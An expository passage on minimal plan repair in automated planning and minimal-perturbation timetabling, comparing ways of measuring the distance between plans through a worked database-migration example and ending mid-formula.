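# Minimal plan repair: how closeness to an approved plan is measured, computed and used to limit an executor's fixes

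## Plans, failures and the case for changing little

Minimal plan repair is the task of changing a plan that no longer works so that it works again, while altering as little of it as possible. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action in advance. Plans often fail during execution, for example because a door is locked, a disk fills up or somebody else has taken the forklift. The executor, whoever carries out the plan, then has to respond. It may be a person, a program or an AI system working from a plan that others made or approved. The executor can replan, which means discarding the old plan and making a new one from the current state, or repair the old plan by changing only the parts that keep it from working.

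Repair is appealing when someone has approved the plan, because a reviewer who accepted a ten-step procedure would presumably rather keep nine of those steps than have a different procedure presented as the same plan. It is less clear that the nine remaining steps would give the reviewer what she wanted.

### What a planner works with

The standard way of describing planning problems goes back to STRIPS, a program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "the robot is in room R1". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe the effects as two lists: an add list of facts that the action makes true and a delete list of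 facts that it makes false. Carrying out action *a* in state *s* therefore gives the new state

*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old facts without the deleted ones and with the added ones. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a repertoire of actions and a goal, which is a condition on the final state. A plan is a sequence of actions (or a partial order, where some steps can go in either order), and it solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

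Under this definition, a plan can solve the problem even if some of its steps contribute nothing. The definition also doesn't cover what a reviewer liked about the plan unless someone wrote it down as a precondition or as part of the goal.

Repairing a plan requires knowing what each step is for, which is usually recorded with causal links. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) write a causal link as a triple ⟨*e*, *p*, *t*⟩, where action *e* established the fact *p* and the later task *t* has *p* as one of its preconditions. For example, if a robot goes through a door to fetch a box, going through the door establishes that the robot is in the box's room, which must be true before it can push the box.

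Causal links also show which unexpected events matter. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a comparison of repair methods for planners that break tasks into ever smaller subtasks, attributes precondition failures to outside events and the actions of other agents. Goldman and colleagues' repair program looks for the first task whose preconditions such an event has made false. If there is none, the plan can go ahead unchanged. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, include a second kind of problem, in which the goals change although the world behaves as expected. An execution failure in the narrower sense is a broken causal link, meaning that a step is due but a fact it needs does not hold.

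### A database migration

Suppose an executor has to move a company's database to a new format. A reviewer has approved a plan of six steps.

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the database to store S1 | S1 has free space | a copy of the data exists on S1 |
| 2. Stop the application | the application is running | the application is down |
| 3. Migrate the data in place | the application is down | the data are in the new format |
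| 4. Check the data | the data are in the new format | the data have passed the check |
| 5. Start the application | the application is down; the data have passed the check | the application is running on migrated and checked data |
| 6. Notify users | the application is running on migrated and checked data | users know about the change |

The goal is an application running on migrated and checked data, with users notified.

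Nothing in the chain of causal links back from that goal requires the copy on S1. Notifying users requires the running application, starting it requires the check, the check requires the migration, and the migration requires that the application be down. The backup is in the plan because the migration overwrites the data in place, and people who run databases want a copy first. The reviewer would probably not have signed without it. The copy is thus an approved property, meaning a feature of the approved plan on which the approval depended, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Here the modeler listed it neither as a precondition of the migration nor as part of the goal, which is an easy thing to forget.

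Then execution begins, and S1 turns out to be full. Step 1 cannot run. Steps 2 to 6 are as executable as they ever were. Three fixes suggest themselves:

- **Fix A** drops the backup and carries out steps 2 to 6 as they stand.
- **Fix B** mounts another store, S2, backs up the database there, and then carries out steps 2 to 6.
- **Fix C** replicates the data to a new server, checks it, switches the application over and notifies users.

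All three fixes reach the goal, if the replication in Fix C counts as the migration. Fix A looks like the smallest change because it only deletes one step, but the repaired plan then overwrites the company's only copy of its data.

### Saved computation

The oldest reason for sticking to a plan is that planning takes a lot of computation. The Stanford robot, a battery-powered vehicle with a radio link to a PDP-10 computer, bumped into things. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson remark that making a whole new plan after every step would remove many execution problems, but they reject the idea as too computationally demanding. They instead used PLANEX, a program that supervised the robot while it carried out a STRIPS plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) gives the details.

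For each point in the plan, PLANEX computed a "kernel", the set of facts that must hold at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every step it tested the kernels from last to first. If the final kernel held, the task was complete. If the kernel before step *i* was the first to pass, the robot carried out step *i*. If none held, STRIPS received the kernels as new goals and searched for a plan that led back to one of them. In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together and discovers that the door on its route is closed. STRIPS supplies a five-step detour through two other doors, and the original plan then resumes at its last step. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, recall a film of the robot at work in which the laboratory's founder, Charley Rosen, moves the boxes about and PLANEX recovers.

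PLANEX preserved the plan's route to the goal and only the steps that route needed, but it did not minimise any measure of change. It jumped to the latest kernel that held, so it skipped every step whose effects were no longer needed. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson count this as a benefit, because STRIPS sometimes left pointless detours in its plans and PLANEX cut them out.

In the database plan, the kernel before step 2 contains only the fact that the application is running, which is true from the start. No later kernel holds yet, so under the same rule PLANEX would begin by stopping the application. It would skip the backup even if S1 had been completely empty, because nothing in the model distinguishes a safeguard from an unnecessary step.

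By 1990 small change had become an explicit aim. In *A Theory of Plan Modification*, Kambhampati (1990) defined the task as solving a new planning problem "by minimally modifying" an old plan. His system, PRIAR, attached to each plan a record of "validations", which are causal links with a little more bookkeeping. Repair meant clearing up inconsistencies in that record: conditions with no support, links that had failed, and links supporting something the plan no longer required. PRIAR removed useless parts, inserted new tasks where support was missing, and passed the result to an ordinary planner to fill in. In the blocks world, a toy domain in which the planner stacks blocks, this saved between 20 and 98 per cent of the effort of planning from scratch.

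Kambhampati and Hendler later named the principle conservatism, which means salvaging as much of the old plan as possible while accommodating the change. They wanted it mainly for efficiency, and they acknowledged where it goes wrong. Their example is a traveller who planned to catch a flight and buy a newspaper at the airport. When the flight falls through, PRIAR keeps the trip to the airport because it is still useful for buying the newspaper, so the traveller goes all the way there for a paper. The database plan has the opposite problem. By Kambhampati and Hendler's test, a part of a plan has no useful purpose if nothing else uses its effects, and PRIAR may prune it. Nothing else uses the backup's effects in the model as written, so PRIAR may prune the backup.

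### People who rely on the plan

Kambhampati and Hendler give a reason for keeping a plan that, unlike efficiency, does not weaken as computers get faster. Once a plan exists, others build on it. Kambhampati and Hendler were thinking mainly of other programs, whose own analyses and commitments depend on the plan's current state. They report that in a manufacturing domain, PRIAR's incremental changes improved the planner's interactions with the specialist programs around it.

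The same point applies to people and robots. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, uses the two Mars rovers as an example. Spirit might count on Opportunity to transmit the results of an experiment to base, so Opportunity has to take that into account if it changes its plan. In the database case, a second team may have scheduled its own maintenance for when the application is down. Fixes A and B still include some downtime, but Fix C may not, and the second team would not learn this from the migration's success.

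### The cost of checking again

In 2006, Fox and colleagues introduced the current term for the resemblance between a new plan and the one it replaces, plan stability, by analogy with stability in control theory. They argued that plan stability is valuable in itself, and compared replanning from scratch with a version of the planner LPG that adapted the existing plan. Adaptation produced more stable plans and could produce them faster. Goldman and colleagues later confirmed both advantages on more than 700 problems from three benchmark domains.

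According to Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, Fox's group valued stability in 2006 partly because it lowers the cognitive load on people watching a plan unfold. Goldman and colleagues say that radical changes after trivial upsets confuse users. Talamadupula's group treat the burden itself as something to minimise. They call it reverification complexity and define it informally as the effort of comparing how an old plan and a candidate replacement would run in the world. A rover's revised plan, for example, must pass review by mission controllers on Earth as well as mechanical and electrical checks on board, and there is less to check when it differs less from the old plan.

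Research up to 2025 on computing the closest possible repair explicitly includes human validation as a reason to keep plans stable. On this account, stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into validating the activities under way, because a stable repair preserves that work. This reason bears most directly on approved plans, but it was the last to emerge. For most of the field's history, the aim was to save computer time.

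### When the reasons disagree

Planning researchers often wrote as if a single notion of closeness served all these purposes. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) tested this assumption in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*. They simulated a warehouse in which packages fall off their carriers and forklifts break down, generated 48 problems with between one and twelve packages, and had the same planner solve them under three instructions: find any plan that works, find the plan with the fewest differences from the old one, or find the plan that breaks the fewest commitments to other agents, such as delivering a package that a packager is expecting.

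Planning from scratch was faster by orders of magnitude, and searching for similar plans was slow even on small problems. This experiment measured something different from Fox and colleagues' experiment, so the results do not necessarily conflict. The LPG variant adapted the old plan, whereas the warehouse planner reused none of its earlier search and had to optimise similarity as well as solve the problem. Starting from an old plan can therefore save time, even though insisting on the closest plan can make planning much slower.

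More troublingly, the plans that stayed closest to the original generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made without regard to the original. Talamadupula and colleagues offer two explanations. The few actions that changed may have been the ones others relied on, and an action that survived may no longer have its old effect because the world has changed. The researchers tested only one domain, which they designed themselves, and weighted every commitment equally, so the ranking might differ in other domains or with other weights. But the result shows that a plan can keep most of its steps and still break commitments that people were counting on.

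The argument from validation is open to the same doubt. Fix A is easy to re-check, since a reviewer has only one deletion to consider and five familiar steps to skim, and a competent reviewer would object to the deletion within seconds. But this helps only if someone reviews the repair. An executor may instead reason that the old plan's approval carries over because the new plan is almost the same. A short list of differences is not enough to justify that reasoning. The executor also needs to know whether a repair that stays close to an approved plan keeps what was approved, which is mostly taken for granted in the case for stability.

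## Ways to measure the distance between two plans

An executor can't "change as little as possible" without a way of counting changes. The usual starting point is the measure that Fox and colleagues used in 2006 to compare replanning with repair. It adds the number of old actions that the new plan lacks to the number of new actions that the old plan lacked:

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Here π is the old plan and π′ is the new one. Both are multisets, so repetitions count but order doesn't. If an action appears *m* times in π and *l* times in π′, then π \ π′ contains *m* − *l* copies of it when *m* is larger, and none otherwise. A plan with two data checks is therefore at distance 1 from an otherwise identical plan with one.

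In the database migration, Fix A drops the backup and adds nothing, so its distance from the approved plan is 1. Fix B drops the step that backs up to store S1 and adds two steps, mounting store S2 and backing up to it, for a distance of 3. Fix C keeps only the check and the notification, drops the other four steps, and adds the replication and the switch-over, for a distance of 6.

These numbers depend on what counts as the same action. Planners normally treat the objects involved as part of an action, so a backup to S2 is a new step rather than a slightly altered old one. If the modeler had also included the server's name in the check, the check in Fix C would be a different action too, and Fix C would score 8.

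The closest repair is not always the shortest. Suppose a robot sets out across a grid with a seven-move plan to reach a key, and after one move it finds a wall that was missing from its map. It could take a new route of six moves that shares only the last move with the old plan. That repair has five new moves and lacks six old ones, so its distance is 11. Or the robot could go back, get around the wall in four moves and follow the old route for the remaining four. This repair lacks only three old moves, so its distance is 7, and it is the closest repair available even though it is two moves longer. (Both totals count the old plan's first move as missing, although the robot has already made it.)

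### What the count leaves out

Talamadupula and colleagues illustrate one gap with two plans, ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂⟩ and ⟨*a*₂, *a*₁⟩. The distance between them is 0, yet they may have quite different results. The same problem could be serious in the database plan. Suppose a clean-up job will free some space on S1 while the migration is running. The executor could then stop the application, migrate the data and make the backup afterwards. This plan has distance 0 from the approved plan, so it ranks as closer than all three fixes, but its backup is worthless as a safeguard because it copies the data after the migration has overwritten it.

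The formula also ignores timing, so moving the whole job from Sunday night to Monday morning adds nothing to the distance. It gives every step the same weight, so skipping the backup adds as much as skipping the message to users. It compares actions by name, not by what they do. Replacing a command with another that has the same effect counts as two changes if their names differ. If a command stays in the plan but now does something else because the world has changed, the formula counts no change.

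Many of the alternatives come from diverse planning, where a program looks for several plans that differ as much as possible, for example so that a user whose preferences are unknown can pick one. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, compared plans by their actions, their causal links and the states they pass through. Nguyen, Do and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, state the underlying assumption that plans which differ in such basic features are less likely to be equally good in the user's eyes. That is reasonable for offering a user a choice of plans, since a wrong guess only makes the selection a little worse. Extending approval to a nearby plan requires the much stronger assumption that two plans which barely differ are both acceptable.

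### Order, causal links and visited states

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the first *i* steps of one plan and the first *j* steps of the other, then

*d*(*i*, *j*) = min { *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* },

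where *c* is 0 if the two plans' latest steps are the same and 1 if they aren't. The late backup now scores 2, for one deletion and one insertion. Fix A scores 1, Fix B 2 and Fix C 4. Srivastava and colleagues also mention Hamming distance, which compares plans position by position. That is too strict for repairs. Fix A would differ from the approved plan at every position, because each surviving step moves up by one.

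Causal links say more about how a plan works. If *C*(π) is the set of links in a plan, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance as

δ(π, π′) = 1 − |*C*(π) ∩ *C*(π′)| / |*C*(π) ∪ *C*(π′)|,

which runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. Talamadupula and colleagues simply count the links that only one of the plans has.

The approved database plan has five links between steps (stopping the application supports both the migration and the restart), and none of them involves the backup. Fix A keeps all five, so its distance is 0. Fix B adds one link, from mounting S2 to backing up there. Fix C removes all five and adds three, so its distance is 8. Nguyen and colleagues also count links from the initial state. By that measure, Fix A loses the link between the free space on S1 and the backup, so its distance is 1.

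Comparing states brings in what the steps do to the world. Nguyen and colleagues first define the distance between two states as the share of facts that they don't have in common,

Δ(*s*, *s*′) = 1 − |*s* ∩ *s*′| / |*s* ∪ *s*′|,

and then average it over the two plans, comparing the states after the first step, after the second step and so on. They offer two ways of handling plans of unequal length. Either each extra state of the longer plan counts as completely different, or the shorter plan waits in its final state until the longer one has finished.

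This technicality can change how the fixes rank. The scores here use the facts in the migration plan, except the free space on S1, and treat Fix C's switch-over as replacing the old running application with the migrated one. If extra states count as completely different, Fixes A, B and C score 0.69, 0.77 and 0.86. If the shorter plan waits, they score 0.56, 0.69 and 0.62, which makes Fix C closer to the approved plan than Fix B. The late backup scores 0.28 either way, so comparing states detects the change of order but still ranks the late backup as the closest repair.

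The three kinds of comparison can disagree even on toy problems. Srivastava and colleagues describe three plans that reach the same goals. The first has three actions in parallel, the second has the same three in sequence, and the third is a sequence with two of those actions replaced. The first two plans are identical when compared by their sets of actions or their causal links, but the second and third are identical when compared by the states they visit.

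The same researchers then measured how much the measures disagree on six logistics problems. They had a planner produce sets of plans that were far apart on one measure and checked how far apart the plans were on the others. Plans chosen for different actions were on average 1.26 times as far apart in their states as in their actions, and almost twice as far apart in their causal links. But plans chosen for different states or different links were less than half as far apart in their actions. These results show that the choice of measure changes which plans a planner finds. They don't give the error to expect in a repair, because they come from a single domain and from a planner that was spreading plans out.

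Later researchers found further problems. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* reports that two diversity measures fail to tell similar plans apart or to pick out plans with superfluous actions. Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, object that earlier measures lack a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. They ask how surprising one plan is to somebody who already knows the other. The ideal answer uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, which no program can compute in general. Goldman and Kuter therefore approximate it with an ordinary file compressor. If *Z*(*x*) is the compressed size of plan *x*, and *xy* is the two plans written one after the other, the distance is

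NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*Z*(*xy*) − min{*Z*(*x*), *Z*(*y*)}) / max{*Z*(*x*), *Z*(*y*)}.

Compression-based measures count two plans as close if knowing one helps to compress the other. They handle repeated patterns well, but they count a missing backup step as a small difference because it removes little text, even though the omission can matter much more.

In *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, Bryce compares plans by meaning instead, because plans that look different can be semantically identical. A landmark is something every successful plan must bring about at some point, and a disjunctive landmark is a list of alternatives, at least one of which every successful plan must achieve. Bryce's measure compares which alternatives each plan achieves. For the migration, one such list might be "the data are in the new format on the old server, or on a new one". Fixes A and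 B would achieve the same alternative as the approved plan, but Fix C would not. The backup is not a landmark, because a plan can reach the stated goal without it.

### Disruption to the world

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, drop the old plan from the comparison altogether. They count the facts that differ between the world before a plan and the world after it:

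disruption(π) = |*I* △ Γ(*I*, π)|

*I* is the initial state, Γ(*I*, π) is the state in which the plan ends, and △ gives the facts that are true in only one of the two. In their example, a truck at location C has to take a green package from C to A and a blue one from B to C. Two plans do this with the fewest possible actions. One leaves the truck at A, so all three objects end up in new places. Each move makes one fact false and another true, which gives a disruption of 6. The other plan brings the truck back to C, so only the packages end up in new places and the disruption is 4.

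The researchers link the idea to work on avoiding side effects, which assumes that the goal was underspecified and that changes nobody asked for are unwelcome. This fits the database case, since the reviewer never asked for the old data to be destroyed, but Fix A still has the lower disruption score. Fix B scores 2 higher because it ends with two facts that Fix A lacks: S2 is mounted, and it holds a copy. If the modeler adds the fact "the data exist in the old format", which Fix A makes false and Fix B keeps true, the gap shrinks to 1, and Fix A still scores lower. The measure also does not count temporary changes. An application that is down for a minute scores the same as one that is down for a week, as long as both are running at the end.

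### Weights and commitments

One remedy is to give important steps more weight, so that the distance is the total weight of all the steps dropped or added. Suppose the reviewer gives the backup to S1 a weight of 10 and every other step a weight of 1. Fix A, which drops only that backup, scores 10, while Fix B scores 12 because it also adds two other steps. The weight is attached to the backup to S1, but the reviewer wanted a copy of the data, and that backup was only one way of getting it.

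William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati had made a similar argument in 2005. According to Talamadupula and colleagues, they regarded sensitivity to commitments as the hallmark of replanning, whereas Fox's group had argued for stability. Such a commitment can come from a non-refundable deposit or from other agents' reliance on the plan.

Talamadupula and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who flies from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas. The traveller has told a friend there, who arranges to come to the airport. When a cheaper fare turns up, the traveller is free to change the itinerary but still owes the friend the meeting. A new itinerary could replace both flights and keep the meeting, or keep the first flight and leave too little time for the meeting. On this view, similarity to the old plan is at best a stand-in for commitments. Talamadupula and colleagues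 concede that in extreme cases the most similar plan may also keep the most commitments. But they argue that unexpected changes usually make it impossible to keep large parts of the old plan, and that similarity is a poor guide once the plan's structure has to change much.

They therefore write commitments as conditions on the state of the world, each with a penalty *p*, and score a new plan by

Σ *p*(*g*), summed over the commitments *g* that the plan breaks.

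The penalties make these soft goals, which a plan may miss by incurring a penalty. If they were hard requirements, there might be no valid plan, since the event that broke the old plan may also have made some commitment impossible to keep.

Stability has one advantage: it needs only the old plan, whereas somebody has to write the commitments down. In the database case there might be three commitments: a copy of the old data exists before anything overwrites it, the second team gets its maintenance window, and users hear about the change. Fix A and the late backup both break the first, Fix C breaks the second if the application never goes down, and Fix B breaks none.

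| Measure | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C | Late backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps dropped or added | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Steps dropped only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Causal links between steps, lost or added | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Visited states (shorter plan waits) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Weighted steps (backup to S1 = 10) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Commitments broken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

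Only the last row puts Fix B first.

### Testing one measure against another

*The Metrics Matter!* compared the two positions directly in a warehouse experiment. The plans most similar to the original generally broke the most commitments. To make the comparison fair, Talamadupula and colleagues turned both into soft goals for the same planner, SGPlan5. For similarity, they gave each action in the old plan a marker that becomes true when the action runs, and penalized the new plan one unit for every marker still false at the end. For commitments, they simulated the old plan and noted each time a forklift held a package, a package sat on a transport, a tow-truck towed a carrier or a package reached a packager. They penalized the new plan one unit for each of these that it failed to bring about. The planner had 90 minutes for each problem.

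The planner's similarity score counted only dropped steps, |π \ π′|. The researchers reason that other agents need to hear about cancelled steps because they may have relied on them, whereas a human supervisor needs an explanation of additions as well. On the database plan, this one-sided count gives Fix A and Fix B the same score. In the warehouse, the distinction made little difference, and the plans optimised for similarity did better than the others on both the one-sided count and Fox's two-sided one. A failure to find similar plans therefore doesn't explain the planner's poor record on commitments. Plans scored best on whichever measure the planner optimised, and no measure was a good substitute for another.

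Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, tried to get the benefit of commitments without a list of them. An agent often doesn't know who relies on its plan, but it does know which vehicles, tools and keys the plan uses, and others are likely to have planned around those. Babli and colleagues therefore compare actions by the objects in them. Two actions earn one point for each object they share, half a point for a different object of the same type, and one point for being the same kind of action. Dividing by the number of distinct objects and action names in the pair gives their similarity. The distance of a new plan π′ from π is then

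*c*(π′, π) = (1 / |π′|) Σ min [1 − similarity(*a*′, *a*)],

where the sum runs over the actions *a*′ of the new plan and the minimum picks the closest action *a* in the old one.

One of their examples shows why the objects matter. Agent A plans to deliver a package by van and tells agent B where the van will be afterwards. B plans to use it on a road that trucks can't take. Then A's driver drops out, and the van is left in a nearby village. A can either use an available truck or have a new driver fetch the van. On Fox's stability measure, the truck plan is closer to A's old plan, at distance 10 compared with 14 for the van plan. But if A uses the truck, B loses 368 units of time because the van is in the wrong place. On the object-based distance, the van plan is closer, at 0.40 compared with 0.57.

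Babli and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three domains. In logistics, agent A's failure spread to agent B in 16 trials when A's planner repaired for stability and in 7 when it repaired for closeness in objects. The numbers were 13 and 0 in a navigation domain with locked doors, and 12 for both methods with planetary rovers. In logistics, repairing for closeness in objects lengthened A's own plan by 134 time units on average, compared with 54 for stability repair, but reduced B's average loss from 746 to 95. The results deserve some caution because the researchers tailored domains to make agents depend on each other. They also used a different planner for each method, so part of the gap may come from the planners.

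The formula also has a flaw that matters for approvals. It was designed to protect other people's expectations, but it averages over only the new plan's actions, so it ignores steps that were removed. Fix A drops the safeguard, yet its distance is exactly 0 because every step it contains is also in the approved plan. Fix B scores about 0.18 if each backup names the database and a store, and mounting names only the store.

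### What the reviewer has to decide

Telling an executor to make the minimal repair leaves several choices open. The reviewer needs to say when two steps count as the same, because switching a backup to another disk could count as a small edit or as a deletion plus an addition. She also needs to say whether order and timing count, since otherwise a late backup adds nothing to the distance. She needs rules for steps the executor has already carried out and for ties, since two quite different repairs can be equally close to the approved plan.

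Most importantly, she needs to list the conditions that she and others are relying on and decide how to weigh them against the number of changed steps. She can make the conditions strict, so that the executor discards every repair that breaks one and then picks the remaining repair with the fewest changed steps. If the list includes "a copy of the old data exists before anything overwrites them", the executor discards Fix A and the late backup, and Fix B is the minimal repair at distance 3. Without that condition, the same rule selects the late backup, or Fix A if S1 stays full.

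## Minimal changes to schedules and timetables

People who repair timetables have long followed the rule just described, meeting the strict conditions first and then keeping the changes as small as possible. Their task is simpler than a planner's in that they usually start with a fixed list of activities and decide only when and where each one happens, whereas a planner must choose which actions to take.

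### Constraints that change

A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints that rule out some combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain without breaking a constraint. In a university timetable, the variables are classes, each value is a time and a room, and one constraint is that two classes cannot use the same room at once.

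A dynamic CSP changes after it has been solved. Kocjan (2005), in *Symmetric Cardinality Constraints*, describes it as a sequence of ordinary CSPs, each formed by adding constraints to the previous one or deleting some. For example, a broken machine adds constraints, and a cancelled job removes every constraint that involves it. According to Kocjan, the usual response was to recompute the solution from scratch, which does not ensure that the new schedule will resemble the old one. Müller (2005), in *Constraint-based Timetabling*, points out that frequent changes to published airport gates would confuse passengers.

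The minimal-perturbation problem makes resemblance part of the task. El Sakkout and Wallace defined it in 2000 for schedules in which the variables stay the same and the new solution must satisfy every constraint. Barták, Müller and Rudová (2004), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Solving Minimal Perturbation Problems*, dropped both restrictions. Their version has four parts,

Π = (Θ, Θ′, *F*, α),

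where Θ is the old CSP, Θ′ is the changed one, α is the old assignment of values, and *F* matches each surviving variable in Θ with its counterpart in Θ′. For a new assignment β, the set of perturbations is

*W*(α, β) = {*v* : α gives *v* the value *h*, β gives *F*(*v*) the value *h*′, and *h* ≠ *h*′}.

A solution assigns as many variables as possible without inconsistency and, among the assignments that do so, has the fewest perturbations. Where finding the true maximum takes too long, an assignment also counts as a solution if no further variable can be added to it. Because a solution need not assign every variable, the program can return a partial timetable when no complete one exists, and somebody can then relax a constraint and place the remaining classes.

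For the database migration, this definition can favour Fix B, whereas the count of steps favoured Fix A. If the modeler makes the backup's location a variable with the domain {S1, S2}, S1 leaves the domain when it fills up, and the smallest complete repair changes one value, from S1 to S2. Mounting S2 is a new activity with no old value, so it doesn't count as a perturbation. Dropping the backup would leave a variable without a value, which the first criterion rules out as long as a complete solution exists.

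That protection lasts only while the backup stays on the list of activities. If the executor deletes the backup's variable from the changed problem, *F* has no counterpart for it and the deletion adds nothing to *W*. The executor can also still schedule the backup late unless a constraint puts it before the migration.

### Three talks and four slots

Talks A, B and C occupy slots 1, 2 and 3 in a room with four slots. The speaker of talk A can no longer make slot 1, and C has to come after A. Moving A alone doesn't work, because B and C occupy slots 2 and 3, and slot 4 would put A after C. At least two talks must therefore move. There are six valid timetables:

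| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Talks changed | Slots moved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | C | – | 2 | 2 |
| – | A | C | B | 2 | 3 |
| – | B | A | C | 2 | 3 |
| B | A | – | C | 3 | 3 |
| – | A | B | C | 3 | 3 |
| B | – | A | C | 3 | 4 |

Three timetables have the same number of perturbations. Müller allows finer distinctions by giving each move of variable *v* from value *a* to value *b* a weight *w*(*v*, *a*, *b*). If the weight is the number of slots moved, the first timetable has the lowest total, 2 against 3.

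A schedule also has a quality of its own, and the closest repair may be a mediocre one. Lemos, Monteiro and Lynce (2020), in *Minimal Perturbation in University Timetabling with Maximum Satisfiability*, describe two classes in the two best time slots, one of which loses its slot. Swapping the two classes keeps both in good slots but changes both. The smallest repair moves only one class, into a slot that carries a penalty. Müller's combined objective makes the trade-off explicit:

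*h*(β) = (1 − *w*) *f*′(β) + *w* *g*(β).

Here *f*′ measures how bad the new timetable is in itself, *g* is the total penalty for the changes, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose.

### Searching for the smallest change

El Sakkout and Wallace's probe backtrack search handles the easy constraints with linear programming, a fast method for optimising under linear constraints, and the rest with a tree search. For the talks, the easy constraints are that A can't use slot 1 and that C follows A. The first "probe" ignores the rule against sharing slots and minimises the total number of slots the talks move. It puts A and B in slot 2 and C in slot 3, for a total move of one slot.

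The search then branches on the clash. If B must come before A, the next probe puts B, A and C in slots 1, 2 and 3, which is valid and changes the schedule by 2. If A must come before B, the smallest possible change is also 2, but it creates a new clash in slot 3. Resolving that clash can't make the change smaller, so the search abandons the branch and has proved that 2 is the minimum. The method works well when most of the problem is in the linear part. This is often true in industrial scheduling, where many constraints only require one job to start a certain time after another.

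Linear programming is less useful for timetables with arbitrary forbidden combinations. In 2000, Roos and colleagues tried testing every timetable one change away from the old one, then every timetable two changes away, and so on. With 30 meetings and ten possible slots for each, there are 270 timetables one change away but about 8.4 billion five changes away. In *Hybrid search for minimal perturbation in Dynamic CSPs*, Zivan, Grubshtein and Meisels (2011) ran this method on random problems with 20 variables and got no result in reasonable time when the closest solution was five or more changes away.

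Zivan and colleagues noticed that the distance depends only on which old values are kept. A meeting counts as one change whether it moves by one slot or six. Their program first decides which old values to keep, then looks for any workable values for the rest. There are 142,506 ways to choose five meetings out of 30, far fewer than the 8.4 billion ways to choose five and also pick a new slot for each.

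In the talks example, the program first keeps B in slot 2 and C in slot 3. This leaves no place for A, so the program lets C move and puts A in slot 3 and C in slot 4, which makes two changes. Keeping only C in place can't produce fewer than two changes, so the program stops there. This repair is minimal, but it differs from the timetable that probe backtrack search found, because the program counts talks rather than slots and keeps the first of several tied solutions.

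Zivan and colleagues tested the program on 30 meetings with ten slots each, adding conflicts between meetings that had previously been unrelated. One new conflict required one change on average, five required 2.12 and ten required 3.32. The program was up to 10,000 times faster than an earlier algorithm from *Finding Diverse and Similar Solutions in Constraint Programming* (Hebrard, Hnich and colleagues, 2005). That algorithm tightens a limit on the distance each time it finds a solution and stops when no solution is left within the limit. On the larger random problems, finding the closest solution took at most about ten times the effort of finding any solution, and sometimes less. Requiring closeness added far less difficulty here than in the warehouse experiment.

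### University timetables

Müller developed iterative forward search for real timetables, which have hundreds or thousands of classes. The program picks a class without a place, gives it one, and removes any classes that conflict with it. It repeats this until time runs out or the timetable is good enough, and saves the best timetable found so far. To keep the result close to the old timetable, it chooses a class's old place with a fixed probability, typically between 50 and 90 per cent. If the probability is too low, the timetable moves too far from the original, and if it is too high, the search keeps returning classes to places that no longer work.

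For example, talk A takes slot 2 and pushes out B, then B returns to its old slot and pushes out A, and so on. Müller's remedy is to count how often each placement has pushed out each other placement, and to make those that do so repeatedly less likely to be chosen. At Purdue University, the program had to place 830 classes for almost 30,000 students in 50 rooms. When it built a timetable from scratch without the counts, at least five classes were still unplaced after three hours. With the counts, it placed every class and reached its best timetable in about 15 minutes on average. *Minimal Perturbation Problem in Course Timetabling* (Müller, Rudová and Barták, 2005) used the same method to repair an existing Purdue timetable.

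Müller measured closeness more directly in a packing test that resembles a simple timetable. He arranged 200 rectangles to fill between 80 and 94 per cent of a space, then forced some of them to move. The program always found a place for every rectangle, and it moved fewer than 1 per cent of the rectangles beyond those he had forced to move. But the program can't prove that a repair is minimal, because it doesn't search systematically.

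Phillips, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Integer Programming for Minimal Perturbation Problems in University Course Timetabling*, get some of that certainty back by searching small areas exhaustively. Around each class without a place, their program selects a few nearby times and suitable rooms and freezes everything else. Within this neighbourhood it solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable *x*(*e*, *t*, *r*) is 1 if class *e* meets at time *t* in room *r*, and 0 otherwise. The program first maximises the number of classes with a place,

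max Σ *x*(*e*, *t*, *r*).

If that number can't rise, the neighbourhood is provably too small and the program enlarges it. If it can, the program holds the number at its maximum and minimises the disruption,

min Σ *v*(*e*, *t*, *r*) *x*(*e*, *t*, *r*),

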